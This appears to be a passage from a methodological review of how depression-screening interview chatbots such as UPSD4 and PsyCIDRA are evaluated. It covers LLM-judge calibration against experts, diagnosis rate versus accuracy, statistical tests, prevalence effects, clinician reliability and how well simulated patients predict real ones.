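Meng and colleagues found much weaker agreement. Two experts with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 120 of the *StoryMI* conversations. They gave GPT-5-nano's conversations an average of 3.20 for naturalness, while GPT-5-nano gave its own conversations 4.39. GPT-5-nano's scores for naturalness, coherence and empathy had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.01 to 0.10), and GLM-5's correlations were only slightly higher (0.03 to 0.17). Both models' scores correlated more strongly with the experts' on whether the conversation made progress (0.43 and 0.54).

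Some of the low correlations may be due to a ceiling effect. GPT-5-nano gave its own conversations an average of 4.90 for empathy, and scores that hardly vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores. Even so, a scale with a ceiling would be little help in choosing between chatbots.

Coherence and empathy are two of UPSD4's four scales, and naturalness is close to what Cao and colleagues mean by fluency. These results make it unsafe to assume that GPT-4 judged UPSD4 accurately, but they don't show that its judgments were wrong, because the rubrics, models and conversations were different.

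### UPSD4's human check

Cao and colleagues' five human annotators compared 240 pairs of conversations, half involving with-stigma patients and half non-stigma patients. Each half had 30 pairs for each of four comparisons: UPSD4 against the plain model and against the reduced version without strategies, on both GPT-4 and Qwen2. The annotators chose a winner for each of the four qualities without knowing which system had produced which conversation.

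The annotators agreed well with each other (Fleiss' kappa 0.731). UPSD4 won about 85% of the comparisons overall. Two people who each chose it at random 85% of the time would agree on about 75% of comparisons, so a kappa of 0.731 means that two annotators agreed on roughly 93%. The kappa doesn't show whether they agreed with GPT-4.

UPSD4's win rates ranged from 60% to 100%. All of them are whole numbers of wins out of 30, so each pair evidently counted once, though Cao and colleagues don't say how they combined the five votes. With so few pairs, the lowest rates could easily be luck. These are the results for UPSD4 on GPT-4 against its reduced version, with the with-stigma patients:

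| Quality | Gain in GPT-4's score | Pairs won, out of 30 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.46 | 23 (77%) | 0.005 |
| Empathy | 0.10 | 20 (67%) | 0.10 |
| Coherence | 0.47 | 19 (63%) | 0.20 |
| Fluency | 0.04 | 18 (60%) | 0.36 |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither system were better. Only the result for discretion is hard to explain by chance. GPT-4 rated the strategies as improving coherence nearly as much as discretion, but the human votes don't clearly support the gain in coherence.

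With the non-stigma patients, the judge and the annotators disagreed about fluency. GPT-4 scored the full system slightly lower than the reduced one (4.01 against 4.03), but the annotators preferred the full system in 80% of pairs, a result very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

The comparisons with the plain models are much more convincing, since UPSD4 won at least 87% of the pairs for every quality. But the annotators and the model judge were told to reward the same techniques, so their agreement doesn't show that those techniques are a good idea.

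A judge and a clinician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. DeLucia and colleagues found that when a model and a clinician both called a medical answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was missing advice on when to seek help and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Asking annotators to mark the message that decided their vote would show whether their votes and the judge's verdicts had the same basis.

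### Calibrating a judge before using it

Testers can find most of these problems by having experts score a sample of the conversations first. For a test like UPSD4's, with eight chatbots and two kinds of patient, ten conversations from each combination would make 160. The sample needs some very bad and very good interviews, even if testers have to write them. Yang and colleagues did this for their training data because extreme scores were rare.

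At least three experts should score every conversation without seeing each other's scores, the judge's scores or the names of the systems. At ten minutes per conversation, this takes about 80 hours of expert time. Conversations the experts disagree on should stay in the sample, because the full test will include similar ones.

The next step is to calculate agreement separately for each scale, starting with agreement among the experts. If they can't agree on what counts as coherent, the definition needs work before any judge can be checked against it. Once they agree, testers can compare the judge's scores with theirs using weighted kappa, mean absolute error and the average difference.

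Testers can then use half of the sample to work out a correction and the other half to test it. If the judge's scores are about 0.7 points too high throughout the scale, subtracting 0.7 is enough. If they are too high mainly for poor interviews, testers need a correction that depends on the score. No correction will help if the judge's scores are nearly unrelated to the experts', as GPT-5-nano's were for naturalness.

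It is also important to check the average difference for each chatbot separately. If a judge overrated UPSD4 by 0.8 points and the reduced version by 0.4, UPSD4's 0.47-point lead in coherence would really be 0.07. Subtracting the same amount from both scores would not correct this error.

Testers should decide before they see the results when they will stop trusting the judge. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but these are reasonable:

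| Result in the second half of the sample | What to do |
|---|---|
| The experts' weighted kappa with each other is below 0.4 | Rewrite the scale and score the sample again |
| The judge's weighted kappa with the experts is more than 0.1 below the experts' own | Use human ratings for that scale |
| The judge's generosity to two chatbots differs by more than half the gap between their scores | Have people compare those two chatbots |
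| The judge misses a reply that the experts consider dangerous | Have people read every conversation in which suicide or self-harm comes up |

The last rule takes a lot of work to follow, and using a model to choose which conversations people read may not save much of it. In the study by DeLucia and colleagues, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of the answers to find 90% of the incomplete ones. The judge also needs recalibrating whenever its model, its prompt or the type of conversation changes.

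### Who should do the rating

Clinicians are the right people to judge whether an interviewer asked clearly about suicide, followed up an ambiguous answer and responded safely. But people who have had depression, especially those who have hidden it, know more about whether a question would make someone feel ashamed. UPSD4's annotators had backgrounds in psychology, and Cao and colleagues don't say whether any of them had had depression.

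Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence that expertise isn't enough. For one set of conversations, they compared ratings from experts and crowdworkers with ratings from the people who had received the support. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11. They caution that both recipients and crowdworkers may have been generous out of politeness, which would exaggerate their agreement. Still, 0.11 is so low that an expert's opinion of whether someone felt understood is a poor substitute for asking that person.

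It makes sense for clinicians to score clarity and safety, and for people with lived experience to score tact and support. Both groups should rate some conversations on every scale, but their scores shouldn't be averaged. If clinicians find a question suitably direct and former patients find it humiliating, the question needs rewriting, but an average would make it look mediocre.

Recruiting only through clinics would leave out people too ashamed to seek help, so testers should also advertise elsewhere. Raters will read about suicide and self-harm. Testers should warn them in advance, pay them, let them skip conversations and give them someone to contact if the work upsets them.

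## Measuring diagnostic accuracy and diagnosis rate

Tact and empathy matter in an intake interview partly because they should lead to a better diagnosis. Cao and colleagues measured diagnostic performance by diagnosis rate and accuracy. No system scored higher than UPSD4 with GPT-4 on either measure, with either kind of patient. How much its lead means depends heavily on how one counts interviews that ended without a diagnosis.

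### From answers to a diagnosis

GPT-4 fills the nine symptom slots from the conversation. Its prompt has an instruction to update a symptom that is severe and has lasted long enough, but none for one that is real and mild. If a patient has slept a little badly for a month, GPT-4 could leave the sleep slot open, which may prevent a diagnosis, or record the symptom as absent, which makes mild depression look like no depression.

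GPT-4 then assigns a severity class from the completed slots. Nearly all the information about how bad a symptom is has to come from the short reason recorded with each answer. The published prompts don't include the instruction for assigning the class, so it is unclear how GPT-4 chooses between "moderate" and "severe" based on the nine answers.

An interview counts as undiagnosed if any slot is empty at the end or records a refusal. This is stricter than ICD-11's threshold of five symptoms. On UPSD4's list, a patient has enough symptoms for a depressive episode once five slots are true, including depressed mood or loss of interest. The patient can no longer reach the threshold once five slots are false, or once depressed mood and loss of interest are both false. Someone who confirms seven symptoms, including depressed mood, but won't discuss suicide therefore counts as undiagnosed despite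 having more than enough symptoms.

Requiring an answer about suicide makes sense for safety. But the diagnosis rate doesn't distinguish interviews that fail only at that question from those that fail because the chatbot never found out about the patient's mood, and a developer would want to know which happened. Testers can easily also report the share of interviews in which the answers already settle whether the patient has enough symptoms.

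### Counting the unfinished interviews

Let *N* be the number of patients, *D* the number who received a diagnosis and *C* the number who received the correct one. Then:

diagnosis rate = D / N

accuracy = C / N

accuracy among completed interviews = C / D

Accuracy is the product of the other two, so a chatbot can raise it by finishing more interviews or by being right more often when it finishes.

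Cao and colleagues don't say how many patients they used or how they counted undiagnosed patients when calculating accuracy, but most of this can be inferred from their percentages. Every percentage for the systems built on GPT-4 and Qwen2 corresponds to a whole number of patients out of 132, the size of D4's test set. Plain GPT-4's accuracy of 25.00% with the with-stigma patients can't be a share of its 51 completed interviews, because 12 out of 51 is 23.5% and 13 is 25.5%. The undiagnosed patients must therefore be in the denominator, presumably as errors.

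The scoring software probably did not count undiagnosed patients as "not depressed". EmoLLM left about 69 patients undiagnosed. If the severity classes were spread evenly between finished and unfinished interviews, counting them that way would have made about 22 of the 69 correct by default, but EmoLLM got only 19 patients right in total.

Counting undiagnosed patients as errors gives these results for the with-stigma patients:

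| System | Completed | Correct | Accuracy among completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 51 (38.64%) | 33 (25.00%) | 65% |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4, without strategies | 69 (52.27%) | 35 (26.52%) | 51% |
| UPSD4 on GPT-4 | 79 (59.85%) | 45 (34.09%) | 57% |
| Plain Qwen2 | 56 (42.42%) | 29 (21.97%) | 52% |
| UPSD4 on Qwen2, without strategies | 66 (50.00%) | 33 (25.00%) | 50% |
| UPSD4 on Qwen2 | 70 (53.03%) | 40 (30.30%) | 57% |

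With GPT-4, the full system correctly diagnoses more patients than the plain model, but a smaller share of the diagnoses it gives are correct. With Qwen2, it does better on both measures.

### Why the reversal doesn't favour plain GPT-4

The 65% and the 57% are averages over different patients, so plain GPT-4's average could be higher just because it finished only the easier interviews. Suppose UPSD4 completed the same 51 interviews and got the same 33 right, but also completed 28 harder ones and got 12 of those right. Its average would fall to 57%, even though it did at least as well as plain GPT-4 with every patient.

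The published totals don't show whether this happened. The two chatbots completed 51 and 79 interviews, which add up to 130, so there may be no patient who completed an interview with both.

Plain GPT-4's 51 patients seem to have been unusually easy to diagnose. With the non-stigma patients, who answer everything, it completed all 132 interviews and diagnosed 53 correctly (40%). Reluctant patients shouldn't be easier to diagnose than cooperative ones, so the rise from 40% to 65% suggests that the difficult cases dropped out. The prompt that makes with-stigma patients describe severe states may also have changed which labels were easy to match.

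The non-stigma patients also allow a comparison without this problem, because both chatbots completed every interview. UPSD4 diagnosed 71 of them correctly (54%), 18 more than plain GPT-4. This difference is the clearest evidence that UPSD4's interviews produce better diagnoses. Oddly, it comes from patients who hide nothing, so overcoming shame can't explain it.

The reversal could also be due to chance. With so few completed interviews, a 95% interval for the 7.7-point difference runs from about −9 to 25 points.

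A fair comparison of two chatbots reports their accuracy on the patients for whom both completed a diagnosis, alongside each chatbot's accuracy over all patients. The first figure shows which chatbot diagnoses the same patients more accurately, although those patients may be easier to diagnose than average. The second shows what share of all patients each chatbot diagnoses correctly.

### Which part of UPSD4 brings the gain

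For simulated patients with stigma, UPSD4's diagnosis rate is 21.2 points higher than plain GPT-4's. The reduced version, which lacks the nine strategies, is 13.6 points higher than plain GPT-4, though some of that gain may come from its choice of topics and friendly tone rather than its instruction to be unobtrusive. Adding the strategies raises the rate by another 7.6 points.

Most of the gain in accuracy, however, came from the strategies. The reduced version completed 18 more interviews than plain GPT-4 but diagnosed only two more patients correctly. Adding the strategies brought ten more completed interviews and ten more correct diagnoses. The pattern is weaker with Qwen2, where the reduced version accounts for ten of the 14 extra completed interviews but only four of the 11 extra correct diagnoses. A plain request for tact seems to get patients to answer, while the strategies may get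 answers that are more useful for diagnosis.

The evidence for that last step is weak, though. For two accuracies *p₁* and *p₂*, each measured on *n* separate patients, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

For the difference between the full and reduced versions (34.09% and 26.52%, with *n* = 132), this gives a range from −3.5 to 18.6 points, so the strategies could help a great deal or not at all. UPSD4's lead over plain GPT-4 in accuracy is also uncertain (−1.9 to 20.0), but there is little doubt that it leads in diagnosis rate (9.4 to 33.0).

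The formula assumes two separate groups, whereas both versions interviewed the same 132 simulated patients. A paired test uses this. It ignores the patients whom both versions got right or both got wrong, and asks whether the remaining ones split more unevenly than coin tosses would. This is called McNemar's test. The published totals show only that the full version won ten more of these patients than it lost, and that fits very different results:

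| Only the full version right | Only the reduced version right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.20 |

To run the test, Cao and colleagues would need to publish one line per patient, with the label and each system's diagnosis. They could do that without new interviews.

Accounting for pairing can change the conclusion. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, two versions of a diagnosing system read the same 101 transcripts. One agreed with experts on whether to offer a diagnosis in 81 cases and the other in 70. The formula for separate groups gives an interval of about −1 to 23 points for the difference, but the paired interval is 3.9 to 18.0, which excludes zero. Only one version agreed with the experts on 13 of the transcripts, and it was the better version on 12 of those, a split that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0034).

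Even with pairing, a chatbot may do better with the same patient in one interview than in another, so it also helps to run each interview several times and average each chatbot's scores for each patient before comparing the systems.

### A chatbot that never asks a question

Any accuracy figure should be compared with the best score a program could get without interviewing the patient. Yao and colleagues labelled 430 of D4's 1,339 conversations as not depressed, 342 as mild, 368 as moderate and 199 as severe. A program that always answered "not depressed" would be right about 32% of the time if the 132 test patients have the same mix. They probably do, because Yao and colleagues kept the class proportions roughly the same when they divided the data.

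For the with-stigma patients, UPSD4 on GPT-4 beats this program by about three patients, while the other seven systems, including UPSD4 on Qwen2, do worse than the program. For the non-stigma patients, all eight systems beat it.

An accuracy of 34% is therefore poor evidence of diagnostic skill, though the interviews may still have been useful. The program never leaves anyone undiagnosed, and the with-stigma prompt can make a healthy patient sound ill, which lowers an attentive chatbot's score.

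The program also has a diagnosis rate of 100%. A chatbot could get the same rate by recording every refusal as a denial, so a high diagnosis rate is weak evidence of good diagnosis unless accuracy also rises.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each of the four classes. A chatbot that always gives the same answer then scores 25% whatever the mix of patients, because it gets one class entirely right and the other three entirely wrong.

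### What one accuracy figure hides

A confusion matrix shows how often patients with each label received each diagnosis. This invented one has 132 patients in D4's proportions:

| Label in the profile | None | Mild | Moderate | Severe | No diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 42 |
| Mild | 10 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 34 |
| Moderate | 3 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 6 | 36 |
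| Severe | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The chatbot named the correct class 63 times, an accuracy of 48%. Of its 49 wrong diagnoses, 41 were off by only one class. However, 18 of those 41 confused mild depression with no depression, a mistake that could determine whether someone is offered help.

The worst errors are in the bottom row. The chatbot recognised only six of the 20 severe cases, told two of these patients they were not depressed, and gave six no diagnosis. Its accuracy would have been the same if it had recognised all 20 severe cases but got 14 more healthy patients wrong.

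The first test of a screening chatbot is whether it can distinguish people with depression from people without it. **Sensitivity** is the share of depressed patients whom the chatbot identifies as depressed, whatever severity it assigns. **Specificity** is the share of patients without depression whom it identifies as not depressed.

Undiagnosed patients complicate both sensitivity and specificity. The invented chatbot found depression in 59 of the 90 patients who had it, for a sensitivity of 66%. If its developers left out the 16 depressed patients without a diagnosis, they could report 80%. Leaving out the undiagnosed patients without depression would raise specificity from 67% to 74%. Both sets of figures are legitimate, but the higher ones describe only patients who were willing to answer.

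Cao and colleagues did not publish a confusion matrix, so UPSD4's sensitivity and specificity are unknown and could be much better than one would expect from the 34%. The best F1 score among models trained to classify D4's conversations was 0.80 for distinguishing depressed from not depressed, but only 0.52 for all four classes. Yao and colleagues, who trained the models, consider the two-class results good enough for screening.

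Counting near misses can also change how we interpret a comparison between chatbots. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, the full system named the exact disorder in 49 of 81 simulated cases, and a simpler one in 42. But they chose the right family of disorders almost equally often (61 and 60), so the full system's advantage was in telling related disorders apart.

Even a good matrix covers only the final diagnosis, so testers also need item scores like PSYCHE's, and patients whose symptoms vary.

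### The same chatbot in a healthier population

Sensitivity and specificity don't show how far to trust a particular result, because that also depends on how common depression is among the people tested. The probability that a positive result is right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a chatbot has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%, figures chosen only for illustration. In D4, 68% of the cases are depressed. That is far more than in most places where people might use a chatbot. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), major depression affected between 19% and 37% of adult patients at four academic psychiatric centres, with 28% at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). About 3.8% of the world's population had depression in 2019, according to *Psychometric Validation of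 the German International Depression Questionnaire*. For every 1,000 people tested, the results would be:

| Share with depression | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | A positive result is right | A negative result is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (D4) | 578 | 48 | 92% | 73% |
| 28% (UCLA) | 238 | 108 | 69% | 94% |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% | 98% |
| 3.8% (world population) | 32 | 144 | 18% | 99% |

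At 10% prevalence, most of the people the chatbot flags don't have depression. It may still be useful if a clinician then interviews them, since a negative result is nearly always right. But it would be a bad choice for telling people directly that they are depressed. A developer who reported only that 92% of positive results on D4 were correct would badly mislead readers about how the chatbot would perform in public use.

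The last two rows of the table are probably optimistic, because the table uses the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. A general population contains more mild and borderline cases than a clinic does, and those are harder to classify.

### How well clinicians agree

All these figures are calculated as if the label in the profile were correct. Psychiatry has no blood test for depression, so the usual standard is a clinician's judgement, and clinicians often disagree.

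The DSM-5 field trials measured agreement between clinicians under fairly ordinary conditions. At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. For major depression in adults, the pooled kappa was 0.28 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.35) and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 between centres. For post-traumatic stress disorder, it was 0.67.

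If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of patients, they would agree on 58% of patients by chance. With a kappa of 0.28, they agree on about 70%, and when one diagnoses depression, the other does so only about half the time. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, called the poor reliability "obviously a problem", especially because the criteria had not changed from the previous edition.

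Part of the disagreement came from patients with several disorders. One clinician might diagnose depression, an anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, while another might attribute all the symptoms to post-traumatic stress disorder. They would then agree on that diagnosis but not on the other two.

Clinicians agree much more when they have the same information. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater watched videos of a tenth of the structured interviews, and kappa for major depression was 0.84. In the ICD-11 reliability studies, both clinicians attended the same interview, according to *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria*. That design may help explain why *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* calls the agreement on depression substantial.

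Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose two written cases each. For the depression case, 88% chose a depressive disorder. Agreement across all nine cases was much lower, at 0.48 on a scale interpreted like kappa, mainly because of the schizophrenia-spectrum cases.

A large part of the disagreement in the field trials probably arose in the interviews, because two clinicians ask different questions and a patient may give different answers on another day. A simulated patient's label doesn't reflect this uncertainty, since D4's clinicians judged a fixed portrait and transcript.

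The four severity classes are also a weak point. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* describes severity grading as unsatisfactory in both ICD-11 and DSM-5, and recommends considering a simple rating scale for it. Confusion between moderate and severe may therefore be partly due to how the classes are defined.

Errors in the labels limit how well even an excellent chatbot can score. If a chatbot is right about the presence of depression in 90% of cases, the labels are right in 85%, and their errors are unrelated, the two will agree in 78% of cases (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). If the chatbot and the clinicians make the same mistakes, agreement will be higher even though the chatbot is no more accurate.

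The field trials' report suggests that a single assessment may not be enough for diagnoses with low agreement. In a test with real patients, at least two clinicians should interview each person without knowing the others' conclusions or the chatbot's. Testers can then report the clinicians' agreement with each other next to the chatbot's agreement with each of them. A kappa of 0.3 between the chatbot and a clinician looks poor by itself, but not if the clinicians' kappa with each other was also 0.3.

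### When no diagnosis is the right answer

A chatbot's diagnosis rate rises with every diagnosis it makes, including wrong ones. With the with-stigma patients, plain GPT-4 made 33 correct diagnoses and 18 wrong ones, and left 81 patients undiagnosed. UPSD4 on GPT-4 made 45 correct and 34 wrong ones, and left 53 undiagnosed. It therefore made 12 more correct diagnoses than plain GPT-4 and 16 more wrong ones.

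Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a wrong diagnosis is. Suppose a correct diagnosis scores one point, a wrong one loses *w* points and no diagnosis scores zero. UPSD4 then scores 45 − 34*w* and plain GPT-4 scores 33 − 18*w*, so UPSD4 is better only if *w* is below 0.75. The case for the Qwen2 version is much stronger, because it gave 11 more correct diagnoses than plain Qwen2 and only three more wrong ones. It is better as long as *w* is below about 3.7.

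These calculations treat all wrong diagnoses alike, although calling a moderate case severe is much less harmful than telling a suicidal person that nothing is wrong. Leaving someone undiagnosed can also be harmful, unless the chatbot refers them to a person who can finish the assessment.

A chatbot is sometimes right not to give a diagnosis. If a simulated patient refuses to discuss suicide however the chatbot asks, the chatbot should report that this remains unknown. UPSD4's scoring counts that report as a failure. Testers know in advance which patients will refuse, so they can score a justified decision not to diagnose separately from an interview the chatbot failed to finish.

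*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (October 2026) is a good example of current practice. In its system, PsyCIDRA, one agent conducts the interview and another reads the transcript and writes a report for a clinician. The report lists the evidence for and against each possible disorder and what is still missing. It ends with up to three ranked hypotheses, or none if the transcript supports no disorder.

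The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with direct prompting, in which the same model interviews and diagnoses without the added tools and guidance. On 53 simulated cases from development, they also combined each interviewer with each diagnosing system. With GPT-5.6 Terra, changing the interviewer raised the number of correct first-choice diagnoses from 39 to 44, and then changing the diagnosing system didn't raise it further. With the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the diagnosing system made more difference. This design shows whether a chatbot needs to ask better questions or draw better conclusions. UPSD4's test couldn't show that, because all its chatbots shared one diagnosing procedure.

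PsyCIDRA's accuracy fell from 83.0% on the development cases to 60.5% on 81 new ones. The new cases covered a wider range of disorders, which may explain much of the fall, but the drop also shows the risk of reporting results only for patients the developers used while improving the system. Direct prompting scored 51.9% on the same new cases, and the paired 95% interval for the difference was −2.0 to 18.9 points. These figures are not comparable with UPSD4's 34%, because PsyCIDRA had to name the exact disorder, while UPSD4 had to name only the severity of one.

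PsyCIDRA also gave high-confidence ratings more sparingly. Direct prompting marked 46 diagnoses as high-confidence, and 15 of them were wrong. PsyCIDRA marked only five as high-confidence, and all five were correct. Five cases are too few to rely on, but more cautious ratings would be more useful to a clinician reading the reports.

The researchers then had the interviewers talk to 101 adult volunteers in Iran. Two psychologists read each transcript without seeing the systems' reports, and decided on a diagnosis in 43 cases and on none in 58. Both diagnosing systems read all 101 transcripts:

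| | Direct prompting | PsyCIDRA's diagnosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a diagnosis when the psychologists did | 43 of 43 | 42 of 43 |
| Offered none when the psychologists offered none | 27 of 58 | 39 of 58 |
| Ranked the psychologists' diagnosis first | 26 of 43 | 29 of 43 |

Direct prompting scored higher than the agent on UPSD4's measure, diagnosis rate (73% against 60%), but the psychologists thought the transcripts didn't support most of its extra diagnoses. The agent's small lead in naming the disorder could easily be chance (p = 0.45), so its real advantage was that it made fewer unsupported diagnoses.

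The psychologists are an imperfect standard. Their saved records differed at first in 21 of the 101 cases, 13 of them over whether to offer any diagnosis, and they settled these differences by discussion. More importantly, they saw only what the chatbot had asked about. If it never asked about alcohol, the psychologists and the diagnosing system could both miss a drinking problem and still agree perfectly, so an empty report doesn't mean that the person is well.

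### A model results table

The table below shows UPSD4's results for the with-stigma patients as a full report might present them, with 95% intervals in brackets. The first column gives the results for the program that always answers "not depressed", assuming the patients match D4's mix. The gaps could all be filled in from the saved conversations.

| Result | Always "not depressed" | Plain GPT-4 | UPSD4 without strategies | UPSD4 |
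|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rate | 100% | 51 of 132: 39% (31–47) | 69 of 132: 52% (44–61) | 79 of 132: 60% (51–68) |
| Accuracy | About 32% | 33 of 132: 25% (18–33) | 35 of 132: 27% (20–35) | 45 of 132: 34% (27–43) |
| Accuracy among completed interviews | About 32% | 33 of 51: 65% (51–76) | 35 of 69: 51% (39–62) | 45 of 79: 57% (46–67) |
| Wrong diagnoses | About 90 | 18 | 34 | 34 |
| No diagnosis | 0 | 81 | 63 | 53 |
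| No diagnosis because the patient would refuse any wording | 0 | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Balanced accuracy over the four classes | 25% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Sensitivity for any depression | 0% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Specificity | 100% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Severe cases classed as not depressed | All | Not published | Not published | Not published |
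| Patients whom only this system, or only full UPSD4, got right | Not published | Not published | Not published | Does not apply |

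## What simulated results predict about real patients

Suppose a chatbot has passed every test so far. Its simulated patients vary as real ones do, its judge agrees with experts, and it names the right severity class more often than its rivals. A clinic that is thinking of using it still has to ask whether its own patients would be better off. That depends on a chain of five links:

| Link | What has to be true | What a simulation can test |
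|---|---|---|
| Patient behaviour | Real people respond to the chatbot as the simulated ones did | Nothing, without data on people |
| Disclosure | The questions bring out what people would otherwise hold back | Whether the chatbot can satisfy the rule for disclosure that the tester wrote |
| Correct assessment | The chatbot draws the right conclusion from the answers | Whether its conclusion matches the profile |
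| Appropriate action | Someone does the right thing with the result | What the chatbot recommends, but not whether anyone follows it |
| Better outcome | The person gets better or comes to less harm | Nothing |

A simulation tests the third link best because the tester wrote the patient's profile and knows the correct answer. Cao and colleagues did not test beyond this link, since UPSD4 assigns a severity class but nobody acts on it.

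A chatbot that suggests appropriate diagnoses may not recommend appropriate treatment. When psychiatrists acted as patients for the chatbot that Schmidgall and colleagues had trained, other psychiatrists rated its list of possible diagnoses as appropriate in 68.3% of the interviews, but its recommended treatment as comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7%.

### 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios

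A randomised study of medical advice shows how much can go wrong when people use a capable model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults to act out everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

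Some participants got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, chosen at random. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
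|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A simulated user with help from the model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| A person with help from the model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost at two points. In conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that 16 participants gave incomplete information in their first message. Only seven of them mentioned further symptoms later. Participants then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of those were correct.

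Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Most of this did not show up with simulated users. They did better than people, and their results varied far less. GPT-4o played the user ten times in each of 30 combinations of scenario and model. In 26 of them, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

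Simulated users' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated users scored 10 points higher in one scenario than in another, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care and no higher on naming a relevant condition.

These slopes probably understate how well the simulation could predict the level of care. Most simulated scores were 0% or 100%, while human scores fell in between, so even a simulation that ranked the scenarios correctly would have a slope well below 1. With only ten scenarios per model, the margins of error are also wide. But a developer relying on the simulated scores would still have expected about 61% of users to name a relevant condition, when the real figure was barely half that.

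One likely reason for the high scores is that GPT-4o still had medical knowledge, even though it was told it had none. A simulated user that recognises the symptoms of gallstones can mention the relevant ones and identify the right answer when it appears.

The study differs from UPSD4 in ways that limit how directly its results apply. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The scenarios covered general medicine, and the participants weren't ill or ashamed of anything. Most importantly, the participants decided what to tell the model, whereas an interviewing chatbot asks about each symptom in turn and so should miss less. But shame could make people hold back, which would cause the chatbot to miss more.

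### When simulated users predict people's ratings

Simulated users have predicted real results better outside medicine. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 crowdworkers to hold 909 conversations with nine language models, which either tutored them in mathematics or helped them write a document. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a language model rated the new conversations.

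With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when Dou and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile of each user's knowledge or preferences and writing style. For tutoring, the most useful details were about how people interacted, such as how much they wrote and whether they asked for clarification. Evaluating the models this way cost less than 3% as much as using people.

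This is good evidence that a detailed profile helps, but a developer of an interviewing chatbot shouldn't expect correlations this high. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the human conversation that the simulated one was supposed to match, and no such conversation exists for a patient who hasn't yet talked to a chatbot. The correlations also compare 27 averages per task, one for each combination of model and difficulty level or type of document. If everyone gives lower ratings when the problem is harder, part of the correlation can come from the simulator recognising hard problems rather than telling the models apart. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all the models except the two weakest, so there were few other differences between models for the simulator to detect.

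A user's rating is also easier to predict than what a patient will disclose. The crowdworkers knew whether they liked the help they received, and they had no reason to hide it. A simulator that predicts satisfaction well may still mispredict when a person will admit to suicidal thoughts.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) improved the ratings further using the same conversations. Simulators trained for the purpose matched people's ratings better than prompted ones did, whatever the size of the model. However, these simulators rated the human conversations without holding any of their own, so the result shows that they were better judges but doesn't show that they would be more realistic users.

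*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained one assistant against each of several simulators and then had people compare the assistants. What an assistant learned from its simulator did not fully carry over to people or to simulators it had not trained with. A developer who has tuned a chatbot on one set of simulated patients can therefore get an early, inexpensive warning of this problem by testing it on a set built by someone else.

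### The same chatbot with simulated and human patients

The comparison by Schmidgall and colleagues is among the most informative for psychiatric interviews, although psychiatrists played the human patients. The trained chatbot had a smaller lead with the psychiatrists than with simulated patients. Its lead with simulated patients in a given scenario also poorly predicted its lead with a psychiatrist in the same scenario. Across the 60 scenarios, the correlation between the two was 0.14 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.40).

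A developer could therefore have used the simulation to find out which chatbot was better, but not which kinds of patient it was better for. Part of the low correlation must be noise, since each chatbot talked to a psychiatrist only once per scenario and a second interview might have gone quite differently.

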